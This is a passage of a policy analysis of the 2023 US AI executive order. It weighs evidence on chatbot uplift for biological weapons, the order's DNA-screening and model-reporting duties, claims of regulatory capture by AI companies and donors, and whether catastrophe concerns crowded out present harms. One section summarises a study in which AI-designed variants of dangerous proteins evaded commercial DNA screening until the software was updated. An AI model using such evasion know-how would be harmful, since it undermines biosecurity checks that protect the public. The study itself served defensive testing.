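The historical record also gives the sceptics some support. Mouton and colleagues cited a database of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Only 36 of them involved a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Such attacks are evidently hard to plan and carry out. But the fear behind the order was of a single pandemic that might kill millions, and a record of small, failed attacks is a poor guide to how likely that is.

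### A laboratory trial with beginners

The strongest public evidence on beginners came more than two years after the order. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots lacked their usual safety filters, which answers one objection to the RAND study.

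The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and an introduction to chatbots, but no instruction in biology. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

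Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The chatbot group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also tended to get further through each task before they failed.

Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a beginner with a chatbot was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. Under the model, there was a 95% probability that the true ratio was between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so chatbots may have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The probability that they helped at all was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker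 evidence than the main test.

The low success rates were also the trial's biggest problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It makes a very large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one that would still worry a security official.

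The chatbots did not help more for several reasons. They often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. Forty percent of the people with chatbots never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

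In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned the Senate that AI might fill in the missing pieces for attackers within two to three years. The trial took place about two years later, and the beginners in it still lacked many of those pieces. But newer models may be more useful, and so may the same models when used by people who know how to use them. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

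Others judged the models of 2025 to be more dangerous. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) gave examples to show that chatbots could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. However, good advice from a chatbot does not prove that many people could follow it. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology in July 2025, while the trial was running, but only as a precaution. Such a rating gives a company reason to add safeguards but does not measure how much a model helps anyone.

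Chatbots now beat experts on some written biology tests, but in the trial they gave beginners little help in the laboratory. Officials who received only written test results under the order's reporting duty could easily have overestimated the danger. The companies' reports would have been most useful alongside trials like this one, which the order did not require.

### Design tools and the screening of DNA orders

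Biological design tools raise a different question because they could help someone who already has laboratory skills. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA makers use to check orders. They used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*.

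Thousands of variants passed the screening. The researchers and the screening providers then updated the software, and in a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade publication GlobalSpec reported. Since the variants were computer predictions, it is unclear how many would work as real proteins.

The study supports two details of the order's screening provisions, the regular updates to the criteria for dangerous sequences and the yearly tests of screening systems for weaknesses. A list of known sequences that nobody updated would have become less useful as design tools improved. The DNA maker IDT quotes a passage from the project that calls on governments to reward good screening "as the U.S. has done recently". IDT has a commercial reason to like that passage if the rules impose costs on competitors that do not screen, but the weakness in the screening software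 was real.

An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous would be a significant future challenge, since present screening software looks for known ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* points out that someone would still have to make and test any such protein. Checks on DNA orders are therefore useful whether the buyer's design came from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and they would be useful even if every study of chatbots had found no effect.

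The same study gives less support to the rule that companies tell the government about new large models, because the design software was already open to everyone and the rule would not have affected it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that most design tools are open-source and lack safeguards. It also quotes Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects chatbots to start operating these tools for their users. Beginners might then benefit from tools that now require an expert, and testing a chatbot by itself would miss part of the danger.

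The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) casts further doubt on the order's threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. The report appears to be the study the order told the Defense Department to commission. A University of Virginia researcher who summarised it chapter by chapter explains in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) that the Academies regard biological data as the leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. Good data are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

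If data are the main constraint, a new collection of measurements on dangerous viruses could matter more than a thousandfold increase in computing power, but it would not count toward the order's computing threshold. The order's review of government data addressed this problem more directly. The Academies also found that current biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease, according to a summary figure's caption in the first of the posts, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

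The Academies recommended what *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) calls an "if-then" approach, rather than general restrictions based on hypothetical risks. For example, a government might decide in advance that if someone produced a large dataset linking viral genes to how easily a virus spreads, it would restrict access to the data or test the models trained on them. This demands more of officials than the order's reporting duty does, because they have to watch for specific developments, but it places no burden on a company whose large model poses no particular danger.

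### Did the same funders pay for the evidence?

The charge about money is partly right for the early chatbot research and mostly wrong for the later work.

| Work | Funding or backing | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | The paper names no funder; 1a3orn described the uncontrolled papers as funded by Open Philanthropy | Two authors belonged to SecureBio, and one of them also to a foundation for DNA screening |
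| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Unnamed "RAND supporters" and RAND's own income | Open Philanthropy was a large donor to RAND |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | The Forum is an AI industry body |
| Wittmann and colleagues, 2025 | Microsoft researchers led the work | Microsoft develops AI |
| National Academies, 2025 | The National Academy of Sciences and the Defense Department | The government was paying for advice on its own policy |

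The evidence of Open Philanthropy's role in the MIT exercise is indirect. 1a3orn's description comes from an opponent, but the SecureBio employee who replied to the essay disclosed receiving funding from the foundation. Nobody in the discussion denied the link. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* summed up the accusation as being that Open Philanthropy either had supervised its grantees badly or was deliberately paying for propaganda.

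A third explanation, which does not assume bad faith, is that a foundation worried about pandemics will tend to fund researchers who share the worry, and they may be quicker to publish an alarming demonstration than to run a slow, controlled comparison. Someone who had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy commented under the essay that the foundation had almost never asked the organisation to study anything specific. The comment is anonymous and comes from a beneficiary, but it is consistent with the loose terms of the gifts to RAND. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher whom 1a3orn cited for the opposite view that lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

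RAND's null result is the best evidence that the foundation's money did not buy a conclusion. Mouton and colleagues thanked Matheny for emphasising research on AI and biological risk, and 18 of the 45 people who played attackers came from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that had tested Anthropic's chatbot. These people had reason to expect a danger, but RAND still published a finding of no effect. It also publicised the study in its newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). An effective altruist who thought they had earlier spread the opposite claims then wrote *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* to publicise the finding further.

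A null result did little harm to RAND, however, because the study ended with a call for larger experiments, which a donor worried about AI could be expected to fund. The study's publication is good evidence that RAND reported its findings honestly, but the donor may still have influenced which questions RAND studied.

The laboratory trial's funding raises the opposite suspicion, since AI companies would benefit from a finding that their products are harmless. Two of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. They also registered their main test in advance and had an independent statistician assign people to groups, which would have made it hard for a funder to change the main result afterwards. The MIT exercise had no such protections,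 which is a better reason to distrust its conclusion than its funding is.

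## Was this regulatory capture or ordinary expert advice?

The published evidence does not show that AI companies captured the order's biology provisions. Those provisions mainly burdened DNA makers and developers of biological models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain from them. The general duty to report on large AI models is harder to judge, because it applied to both companies and resembled promises they had already made. But one donor had supported so many of the experts that "ordinary expert advice" is a generous description.

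### What capture means

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought an industry might want four things from the state: cash, control over new rivals, help against competing products, and fixed prices. Keeping rivals out is often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then want a share of it. One of his examples was the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed a new trunk airline to start since it was created in 1938.

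Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers came to identify the idea with him. Stigler also held that researchers should infer a rule's purpose from its effects, which makes capture too easy to find. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, repeat another economist's warning that every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner is almost certain to find one.

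Carpenter and Moss reserve the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. They accept that this strict standard may miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are more common.

Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the railroads' federal regulator, because he expected the regulator to gradually adopt the railroads' point of view. They point out that the letter, often quoted as proof of capture, proves only that one interested observer expected it. Jason Matheny's 2017 speech urging effective altruists to take government jobs has the same limitation as evidence.

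A claim of capture therefore has to pass four tests:

1. The regulated industry, or part of it, gains from the rule.
2. The industry deliberately used some channel, such as lobbying or paid advisers, to influence officials.
3. This influence changed the rule.
4. The change left the public worse off.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking at the aims of the statutes Congress has passed. This helps little with the order, since Congress had legislated very little on the dangers of advanced AI.

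Capture can also be a matter of degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the rule still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. Someone who proved that AI companies had influenced the order would still have to show strong capture before concluding that the president should scrap it.

Industries may also want rules that are too weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held a few months after Biden signed the order. Most experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more that companies would obtain weak rules, or none, than that companies would use strict rules against competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews.

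These interviews are useful, but they come from an organisation involved in the dispute. Wei was a fellow at RAND, and the study came from a RAND technology and security centre, apparently the one that Jeff Alstott directs, with money from unnamed "RAND supporters". Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only the influence of companies, so the interviews cannot settle whether a foundation had too much influence.

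### How experts acquire influence without capture

Political scientists have another explanation for why governments adopt the ideas of a small group. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, Haas (1992) argues that officials turn to specialists when they are uncertain about a complicated technical problem. The specialists explain causes and effects, frame the issue for debate and propose specific policies. Haas calls a network of such specialists an epistemic community. Its members have similar values, agree on what causes the problem, judge evidence by the same standards and want to influence policy.

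By Haas's account, it is normal for expert groups to recommend provisions before any official has thought of them. The unnamed RAND researcher who called RAND's recommendations an "influence operation" was complaining about this practice.

Nuclear arms control is a precedent. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) argues that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the shared ideas on which international arms control depended. Because there had been no nuclear war to learn from, leaders relied on the experts' theories and models. Officials in 2023 were in a similar position with AI and pandemics. When nobody has experienced a danger, it is hard to avoid relying on such advice, but there are also no events to correct the experts if they are wrong.

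The theory is less helpful for judging whether experts deserve their influence. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the subject had focused on groups of scientists. AI safety advisers are a more mixed group of scientists, donors, former officials and company employees, whose interests may differ.

The legal scholar James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes something between capture and honest advice, which he calls cultural capture. Regulators may favour an industry without any bribe or promise of a job, because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. In one experiment he cites, officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the platoons had been assigned at random. He also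 describes a visit to a large bank by staff from a new consumer protection agency, during which a bank executive mistook an employee of an older banking regulator for one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Cultural capture is very difficult to prove. An official may agree with a friend because of the friendship, or because the friend is right, or they may have become friends because they already agreed. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was distinguishing it from "plain old ideology".

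### Would the rules have entrenched the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in Politico's October article that licensing would protect the companies that already dominated AI. According to The New American, a conservative magazine that described the article, she was objecting to a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to require a licence for work on advanced AI. Only some companies could meet the conditions, she said, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". The magazine adds that she believed Open Philanthropy was pushing for licences because they would benefit companies in its own network.

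Her economic reasoning is sound. Much of the cost of getting a licence, such as lawyers and paperwork, is about the same for a small company as for a large one, so a safety rule can protect large companies as well as the public. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), an article about the economist Sam Peltzman's views, gives examples from rules that may be good for the public overall. Established drug companies can afford the required tests far better than small innovators can, and many smaller banks closed or sold up after the 2010 banking reforms.

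The order, however, had no licensing system, and its general threshold excluded small developers. An economist told Wei and colleagues in an interview that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training that costs a billion dollars, because the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out.

A former congressional staffer gave a more suspicious explanation of why companies sometimes support regulation. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its costs will hardly rise while its competitors have to catch up. This could happen without a licensing requirement, so this version of Raji's argument fits the order best.

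There is some evidence that technology companies do not usually behave this way. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. This runs against the paper's own argument, which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the danger of capture. But the paper also notes that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

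In the remarks that The New American repeats, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had chosen or placed the fellows. He did not address the separate complaint about entrenchment. A foundation with no control over any fellow could still support a policy that happened to help Anthropic.

Raji's concern is more persuasive as a prediction of what the order might have led to. The Homeland Security study of AI and weapons could have recommended licences. A reporting duty would have made a licensing system easier to run, because officials would have known which companies to include. Even so, Congress would probably have had to pass a law first, and critics could have opposed it then.

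### Did the companies work from inside government?

Senator Ted Cruz made the broader accusation that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside" and pursuing "their own anti-competitive agenda", in 2024 letters to federal agencies quoted by the Washington Examiner. In his letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he also wrote that the order set the government on a path to "protect powerful and established AI companies".

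Cruz's main evidence is a list of personal and financial connections. Besides Matheny's position at Anthropic, he mentions Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. That month, less than three weeks after Biden signed the order, the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and McCauley left when he returned. VentureBeat reported that all the outside directors had connections to effective altruism. Her case weakens Cruz's argument, because people who had just tried to remove the head of OpenAI were unlikely to be quietly serving its commercial interests.

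Cruz's claim would amount to regulatory capture in the strict sense only if a company had also sought to influence the order. The gifts came from Open Philanthropy, and nobody has published evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic asked the foundation, RAND or a fellow to obtain a provision. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic gave him a possible motive, but it does not show that he acted on that motive or that the company asked him to.

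Cruz also doesn't explain how the order would have protected established companies from competition. The reporting duty applied to them first, since they were closest to the threshold. A start-up with a smaller model had nothing to report. He says the order would discourage innovation, which might hurt newcomers more, but his letter to Matheny contains no example of a newcomer the rules would have harmed.

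The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 were a more obvious way for them to influence the order. A think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The companies also employed lobbyists, and according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

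If companies did influence the order, they may have made it more lenient. The order left out the independent reviews that Alstott had proposed. OpenAI and its competitors had an obvious interest in avoiding these reviews, while an effective altruist who feared catastrophe would have wanted them. The limits of presidential power might also explain the omission, so it warrants further investigation but does not prove that the companies caused it.

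*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies try to influence AI regulation. It identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good evidence of the methods companies use, but weaker evidence of whether those methods changed a particular clause.

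Companies can also benefit from accusing others of capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, because a company that wants no regulation has good reason to describe every proposed rule as favoring its competitors. Complaints about capture therefore need the same scrutiny as the policies being criticized, though this does not discredit Raji, an academic who wanted more attention to privacy, misinformation and copyright.

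### The case for ordinary expert advice

RAND's defenders can argue that it had been advising the government for 75 years when Biden signed the order, so officials who asked it about AI were using an established source of advice.

The White House also needed outside expertise. The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek out experts, and that in technology those experts often work for the dominant companies. It says AI is prone to capture because innovation is fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. If the White House had refused to talk to think tanks with philanthropic funding, it might have depended even more on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research partly to prevent this kind of dependence.

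Officials would also have had trouble avoiding effective altruists because, as Sella Nevo of RAND pointed out, anyone with long experience in AI safety had probably dealt with them. This explains the general AI rules better than the biology provisions, since biosecurity was an older field and the White House had other people to ask.

Government officials decided what went into the order. They left out one of Alstott's proposals and weakened most of the others, so RAND did not control the text. But officials can reject several of an adviser's ideas and still depend too much on the rest.

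### Where that defence is weak

People can judge advice more easily when they know who paid for it. VentureBeat's reporter had missed her own sources' ties to effective altruism. In her follow-up, she asked whether AI security experts' beliefs matter if the country needs those experts, and concluded that their beliefs do matter. A policy expert told her that people in Washington tend not to think of AI as a subject on which people have ideological agendas, and that they are mistaken.

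Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND were public, but an official reading a RAND proposal might never have looked them up. The official would be cautious about an oil company's proposal on drilling, whereas RAND's name suggests neutrality. RAND could have largely solved this problem by naming the relevant donors in anything it sent to the White House. It may have done so, but nobody has published what it sent.

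Matheny's and Alstott's former colleagues in the White House may have trusted them more than equally qualified strangers. Kwak was writing about banks and their regulators, but his explanation applies to think tanks too. Officials may also mistake agreement among people who have worked together for independent confirmation, which would make shared assumptions harder to correct.

Other experts may also have had less access. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone writes a proposal is potentially the most important, because it determines what the draft will look like. RAND's spokesman referred to "initial" recommendations, which is less reassuring than RAND presumably intended, because an initial recommendation can have more effect than a long comment on a finished draft.

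It is unclear whether critics such as Raji had a similar opportunity. The order told officials to consult outside groups, but mostly while carrying it out, after the White House had made the main choices. No account compares RAND's access with anyone else's, so readers cannot tell whether RAND was one of many outside advisers during the drafting or one of very few.

### Applying the tests

The four tests give different answers for different parts of the order.

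| Test | DNA screening | Reports on biological models (10²³) | Reports on other large models (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the regulated industry gain? | Perhaps makers that already screened | No clear winner | Perhaps companies that already tested their models |
| Did it deliberately use a channel? | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, in agreeing the voluntary commitments, but no evidence that it used RAND |
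| Did this change the rule? | Unlikely, since most of the content was older | Unknown | Perhaps, in the wording and the lack of outside review |
| Did the public lose? | Unlikely | Perhaps slightly, if the duty discouraged useful research | Perhaps, if the rule was too weak |

DNA makers would have paid for screening and probably passed some of the cost on to scientists, who often pay for DNA out of public grants. Small makers would have paid more per order because some of the cost is fixed. To use invented figures, if screening software and staff cost every maker $100,000 a year, a maker with a million orders a year would pay 10 cents per order, while one with 10,000 orders would pay $10. Part of the real cost would rise with the number of orders.

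Large DNA makers that already screened orders stood to gain the most, because the rule would remove the price advantage of competitors that did not. If anyone captured the screening provisions, it was most likely those makers. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sell DNA, and they cannot have invented the policy for their own benefit, because federal screening guidance dates from 2010, before either company existed.

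An AI company might still welcome DNA screening because, if DNA makers reliably stop dangerous orders, there is less need to restrict what a chatbot can explain. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies use the idea of "dual-use" technology to encourage governments to regulate problems somewhere else. But the order put duties on AI companies as well as DNA makers.

Even if large DNA makers had lobbied for the rule, it would probably have been weak capture at most. Screening makes it harder for an attacker to buy a dangerous sequence, which benefits the public regardless of who proposed it. A later Trump administration order kept the link between screening and research grants. Carpenter and Moss mention repeated decisions by elected representatives as one possible measure of the public interest, so this support from political opponents is modest evidence that the rule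 serves it.

The lower computing threshold is more troubling for small companies, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, achieves 40% of that in practice, and costs $2 an hour to rent:

training cost ≈ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2

A model at the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then cost about $139 million to train, and a biological model at 10²³ would cost about $139,000. If reporting to the government took $50,000 of staff time, it would add less than 0.04% to the cost of the large model but about 36% to that of the biological one.

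The real figures could be different. A company might complete the reports for much less than $50,000, and salaries and laboratory work would make up a large share of the cost of any biological model. But Raji's argument about fixed costs clearly applies better to a small biotechnology company than to a competitor of OpenAI.

It is difficult to see what OpenAI or Anthropic would have gained from this. Their main products were chatbots, which the lower threshold did not cover. They would have benefited only if they expected to compete with biotechnology companies and a reporting duty was enough to hold those companies back. A rule that burdens small biotechnology companies and hardly affects OpenAI or Anthropic looks more like the work of people who were worried about biology. They may have paid too little attention to the burden, which would be a reason to change the threshold but would not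 make the rule a case of regulatory capture.

The general reporting duty was the provision in which the two companies had the most at stake. They had already promised to test their models for biological and other risks, so reporting the results would have been little extra burden, and a competitor with no results to report might have looked careless. But the duty did not require anyone to run tests, which limited this advantage. The companies also had to report plans and security measures that they might have preferred to keep private.

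Whether the public lost depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Under the order, officials would have learned more about powerful models than with no rule, at very little cost. But they would have learned less than under the independent reviews that Alstott proposed, and would have had no power to act on what they learned. If the companies' influence explains why the order was weaker than Alstott's proposal, it is an example of weak capture, close to the opposite of the strict, anti-competitive regulation that Cruz described.

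### Is "capture" the right word for a donor's influence?

Some definitions of capture are broad enough to include capture by a foundation. Stigler wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state for its own purposes. Carpenter and Moss refer to industry in their main definition, but add in a footnote that activists could capture a regulation if they value safety or the environment more than the public does. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes another economist's definition, which covers any process by which "special interests" affect what the state does.

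Open Philanthropy could fit these definitions. It gave unusual weight to preventing global catastrophes, and it funded people and institutions likely to share this priority. If most citizens would have preferred the government's attention and money to go elsewhere, the foundation's influence would have moved policy away from what the public wanted, even if nobody profited.

But a definition this broad covers almost every successful campaign. Kwak notes that critics sometimes accuse the Environmental Protection Agency of being captured by environmental groups, and the same reasoning would apply to civil rights organisations or patients' charities. Used this broadly, "capture" becomes a much weaker criticism. The charge is serious because it means that a regulator serves the industry it was set up to control. Open Philanthropy was not the industry that the order regulated, and its grantees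 mostly wanted tighter controls on AI companies.

A separate problem with the foundation's influence is that money decides which sincere beliefs get heard. The Washington Examiner notes, in an otherwise critical article, that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that some observers think this gives the preferences of the wealthy a larger place in policy discussions. No expert has to change an opinion or break a rule for this to happen. An expert whose concerns match the donor's gets a salary, colleagues and time to write proposals, while an equally good expert with other concerns may have to find a different job.

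The former congressional staffer made a similar observation about companies to Wei and colleagues, saying that industry supports academics who "genuinely have ideological commitments" that suit it, instead of paying them to change their minds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that other special interests can also influence policy. They cite a 2023 paper called *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* as an example, so readers can regard the same network as either an epistemic community or a special interest.

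Whether to call this regulatory capture matters because corporate capture and donor influence need different remedies. Keeping company employees out of rule drafting would reduce capture but would not have affected RAND or Horizon. Donor influence calls for disclosing who funds an adviser's employer, consulting dissenting experts early, and employing enough technical staff in government. Wei and colleagues recommend similar measures against corporate influence. They also recommend independent funding, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. Open Philanthropy was legally independent of the AI companies, but its main donor had invested in one of them.

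## Did concern about biological catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

The order gave officials dozens of tasks on discrimination, jobs, consumers and privacy, and some were due before the main biology work. Surveys and grant records give little sign that fear of catastrophe made people care less about such problems or spend less on them. Critics have a better case about the duties the order placed directly on AI companies, which concerned security and not bias or privacy. None of this evidence shows how Congress would have used its time if fewer people had worried about catastrophe.

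### What the critics claimed

This complaint was common in 2023. According to VentureBeat, critics of effective altruism thought its focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, came at the expense of "current, measurable AI risks" such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention.

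The critics in Politico's October article, as Lazzaro quotes it, feared that Congress in particular would neglect rules to restrain technology companies. Interest in AI of every kind grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so worry about pandemics and worry about biased hiring software could have grown together. The attention given to catastrophe is therefore not enough to prove the critics right. One worry can only have displaced the other if both depended on something in short supply, which might have been officials' and lawmakers' time, the public's concern or donors' money. The evidence for each is different.

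### What the order did about present harms

Sections 6 to 9 of the order cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and Section 10 covers the government's own use of AI. Section 4, which contains the main biology provisions, also covers fake images and other AI-made content. The table uses the White House's text to compare some of the tasks in these areas with DNA screening and the companies' reporting duty.

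| Subject | Task | Deadline | Who would feel the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI (Section 10) | The White House budget office sets minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety | 150 days | Federal agencies |
| Work (Section 6) | The Labor Department publishes principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and monitoring | 180 days | Employers, as advice |
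| Housing (Section 7) | The housing department explains how existing law applies to tenant screening and online advertising | 180 days | Landlords and advertisers, under existing law |
| Criminal justice (Section 7) | The attorney general reports on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons | 365 days | Nobody directly |
| Health care (Section 8) | The health department sets up a programme to record clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days | Voluntary safety organisations |
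| Privacy (Section 9) | NIST writes guidelines on sharing statistics about a group without exposing individuals | 365 days | Federal agencies |
| Fake content (Section 4) | The Commerce Department reports on ways to label and detect it | 240 days | Nobody directly |
| DNA screening (Section 4) | The White House science office writes a framework, and agencies then tie grants to it | 180 days, then another 180 | DNA makers and their academic customers |
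| Large AI models (Section 4) | The Commerce Department requires reports from developers | 90 days | AI companies |

The safeguards in the first row are the best evidence against the critics. They could include testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was involved, and letting people ask a human to reconsider decisions that went against them. The budget office had to issue them 30 days before the screening framework was due. It also had to recommend how agencies should apply them to AI they bought, so companies selling software to the government might have had to meet them too. Federal purchasing could therefore put pressure on software companies much as research grants put pressure on DNA makers.

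The order's requirements do not suggest that present harms were neglected either. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 150 separate requirements, of which 23 (15%) concern testing standards, infrastructure, cybersecurity or weapons risks. In its breakdown by narrower subject, the largest groups are recruiting AI specialists into government and protecting equity and civil rights. Section 4.4, which contains the provisions on DNA and the two weapons studies, has about seven tasks on a plain reading, or roughly 5% of the total.

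Counting provisions gives a one-off meeting the same weight as a new grant condition, so it can't show where officials put their effort. But an administration preoccupied with catastrophe probably wouldn't have written so much about tenant screening. Despite her earlier warning, Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive".

### Where the order favoured security

The critics' case is stronger on what companies had to do. At first, developers of the largest models had to report the results of tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself, but not tests for discrimination or leaks of personal data. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs", so the drafters had thought of such tests but did not ask companies for the results.

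The computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations widened this gap, because training a program that ranks job applicants or tenants takes far fewer. The companies that sold such software were the most likely to be causing the harms that worried the critics, but they would usually have had nothing to report.

The law explains some of the difference. The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, and a president would struggle to argue that a biased hiring tool threatens national defence. Discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, so officials could explain how existing rules applied to new software. No general federal law, however, required makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Several consumer protection agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, are independent, so the order could only encourage them to act.

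Deadlines were also more common for security. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements in Section 4 had a fixed date, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and 50% of those on workers and on privacy. This could have mattered a good deal, because the researchers had found when studying earlier AI orders that outsiders could confirm the completion of far more tasks with deadlines than without.

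But the 90% covers all of Section 4, including fake content and the power grid, so it does not measure the priority given to biology. Some civil rights work, such as enforcing the law against discrimination, is also ongoing and can't be finished by a set date the way a framework for DNA screening can.

### What officials had done before the order ended

When Stanford HAI last updated its tracker of the order, in June 2024, its researchers could verify that two of the main biology tasks were complete. On 29 April, two days after both were due, the Department of Homeland Security had announced its report on AI and weapons and the White House science office had published the screening framework. The National Academies were still setting up their study. The White House considered the companies' reporting duty to be in force from January, but the researchers rated it "in progress", partly because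 the Commerce Department had not revealed which companies had to report.

The budget office acted on the order's most important provision on present harms in 2024, when it issued its safeguards as memorandum M-24-10. However, agencies do not always follow such memoranda. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published three days before President Trump revoked the order, covers both the order and the memorandum. It emphasises that agencies needed more senior leadership for the whole government to act together.

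Work on slow schedules was more likely to be unfinished when the order was revoked, and some of the slowest work concerned present harms. The work on fake content had three steps, ending with guidance on how agencies should label their own images and documents as genuine. If officials had used all the time allowed for each step, that guidance would have been due in June 2025, five months after the order ended. On the same assumption, the health department's plan for AI in medicine would have been due a week after the order ended. Long schedules also affected work on biological and other weapons, since the security reviews of government data would have been due two days after the order ended.

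Most of the tasks did not compete for the same people. For example, the housing department lawyers writing about tenant screening would not otherwise have worked on classifying dangerous DNA. NIST is the most likely exception, because it had to develop specifications for DNA screening and guidance on red-teaming, as well as guidelines on privacy and practical tools for the budget office's safeguards. To test whether biology displaced other work there, a study could compare how many staff NIST assigned to each task and which tasks it finished late.

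### What about Congress?

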